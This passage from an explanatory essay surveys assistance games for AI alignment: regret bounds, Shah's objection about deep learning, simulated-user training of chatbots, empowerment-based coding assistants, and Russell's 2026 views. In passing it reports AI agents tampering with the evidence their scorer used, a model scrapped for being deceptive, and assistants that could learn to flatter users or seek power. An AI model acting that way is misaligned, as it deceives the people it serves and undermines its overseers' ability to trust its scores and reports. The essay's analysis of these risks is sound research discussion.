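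The person's algorithm works out a good pair of policies and rarely changes it. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action so that it can adapt when the person does change. The person therefore has to follow an algorithm too, which few clerks would do. The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful. With ten actions for each player, the T^(3/4) bound contains a factor of 100, so even without its constants and logarithms it guarantees nothing in the first 100 million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

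The sequence of θs must also be fixed before play begins. If an adversary could choose each θ after seeing the players' past behavior, in a game with three values of θ and two human actions, the players could fall short of the best pair by at least 1/6 per round forever.

The 63% limit applies to the hardest games, and others can be much easier. The one-round method of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoids the difficulty because it requires a separate signal for every goal, whereas here six kinds of patient share two keys. The theorems also don't cover long tasks with a single goal, such as building a house.

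### Would a trained network reason like the assistant in the game?

Rohin Shah likes assistance games as a framework but doubts that they suit deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's advanced AI. Training a neural network means searching a vast range of possible programs for one that scores well. The intelligence is in the program this search finds, so that program would itself have to keep track of what people might want and narrow it down by watching them. But designers only constrain what the program does on the training examples, and many programs would behave identically on those, including some that don't reason like the assistant in the game at all. Shah would be keener on the framework if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

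AssistanceZero is not a clear counterexample, even though it explicitly predicts the goal and uses explicit search. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the house instead of 27.0%. The learned program choosing the blocks might have been weighing up possible houses, or it might have learned a rule such as "when the person breaks a block, break the others like it". These could lead to different actions if, say, the person broke a block by accident. The same network also has to predict the house, so it probably represents some uncertainty about the goal, but this doesn't show how it uses that uncertainty when it acts.

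The assistant in the formal game receives no score that it could inflate, but a network trained by reinforcement learning needs one. In the Minecraft game, the simulator calculates the score from the true plan, and the assistant cannot affect the calculation. An assistant with broad access to computers may be able to affect how its score is calculated, and OpenAI's agents have already tried to tamper with the evidence their scorer used.

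### Language models and simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a chatbot through an assistance game. The actions are chat messages, and θ is a description of the task the user wants done. One language model plays the user. Another sees the description and judges, at the end of the conversation, whether the assistant has completed the task. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and it would gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would still give it a low score. For a programming assistant, θ could include tests that the user never sees, which would encourage the assistant to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed.

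Parts of this plan now exist. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants by reinforcement learning on whole conversations with a simulated user. Language-model judges, which are given the user's goal, then rate the assistant's responses. The assistant isn't given the goal, so the set-up has the structure of an assistance game with the user's intent as θ. But the score is still a judge's rating of the responses, and an assistant could learn to get high ratings without serving that intent.

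*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) lists several other projects from 2025 and 2026 that train assistants on conversations with simulated users, including one that scores every turn to discourage deception. The paper's simulated users also evaluate the assistant after each turn, from the user's point of view. This could make the simulated users more realistic, but an assistant trained to maximise their evaluations would again have a reason to please the user rather than help.

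The simulated user is the human model in these projects. Researchers usually make one by training a language model on real chat logs to write the user's messages for a given intent. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* warns that an assistant trained with a language model that only role-plays the user may learn to handle only a narrow range of conversations and do badly with real people. The Minecraft assistants had the same problem when they trained with unrealistic builders.

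None of this answers Shah's objection. Training that scores whole conversations against a hidden intent should favour programs that find out what the user means, but it doesn't determine how the selected program does this or how it will behave in situations the simulated users never created.

### Helping without inferring utility

Another approach is to help people without working out what they want. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train programming assistants to increase the user's empowerment, which means how much the user's actions influence what happens next. The standard definition for someone in state s is

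empowerment = max I(next n actions; state after n steps | s)

I is mutual information, the number of bits that the later state reveals about the actions, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. In the stockroom, if the supplier has run out of B and sends A instead, both keys lead to the same result, so the clerk's empowerment is 0 bits. An assistant that finds another supplier of B raises the clerk's empowerment to 1 bit, without knowing which medicine patients need.

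Mutual information is hard to calculate for text, so Ellis and colleagues use a shortcut. If a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the program. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. For each training example, a language model finds the longest continuation of a program that satisfies

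−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

With η = 0.32, a continuation must have a combined probability above about 0.8 to be worth suggesting. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6, the combined probability is 0.91 for the first three and 0.55 for all four, so the assistant learns to suggest three.

This needs no ratings and no guess about the programmer's goal. The training data were a language model's attempts, rather than people's, at 4,138 programming problems. On average, the resulting assistants nearly tripled a simulated programmer's success rate compared with assistants trained by ordinary imitation.

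Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study with 18 people, using a looser threshold of η = 4. They compared their assistant with an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit:

| | Empowerment | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
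| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were all statistically significant. But participants rejected more than 90% of the better assistant's suggestions. The study also did not compare that assistant with one that tries to infer the user's goal.

Unpredictability is only an upper bound on empowerment. A variable's name may be hard to predict but have little effect on the program, so the assistant will stop there just as it does before an important decision. The autocomplete assistant in the Minecraft game similarly acted only when it was confident of the person's next move, and it built about 2% of the house. Finishing the predictable parts is probably more useful in programming, which involves a lot of routine text, than in tasks where most of the work depends on the particular goal.

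Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of the assistance game, in which the person's influence stands in for their unknown utility. An assistant that doesn't infer utility can't conclude that the clerk types for the sake of the log. But the designer still has to decide which outcomes the person should be able to influence, which in the coding study were the contents of a file. People may also prefer a finished job to more choices. And the designer has to make sure the system empowers the right party, since an assistant trained to empower itself would seek power, as Ellis and colleagues note.

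### Russell's position in 2026

Russell, whose three principles made assistance games a proposal for the whole field, now regrets popularising the idea of "aligning" AI. In October 2026, OpenAI had just scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to release, because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

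InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that Russell first used the term in 2014. Russell objects that people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want and help us get it, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

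This is consistent with assistance games, in which the machine starts out uncertain and keeps learning from people. It also bears on the dispute about fully updated deference. If nobody can know exactly what people want, an assistant that becomes certain of it has made a mistake, and people will need to be able to correct it.

Russell does not expect companies to solve the problem alone. InternetUA reports that he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and called instead for governments to certify models before they go on the market, as they do with passenger aircraft. *‘Significant loss of control’* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) reported a further warning from Russell about AI agents. Certifying a learned assistant would face the difficulty Shah describes, because inspectors, like trainers, can observe what a program does only in the situations they think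 to test.
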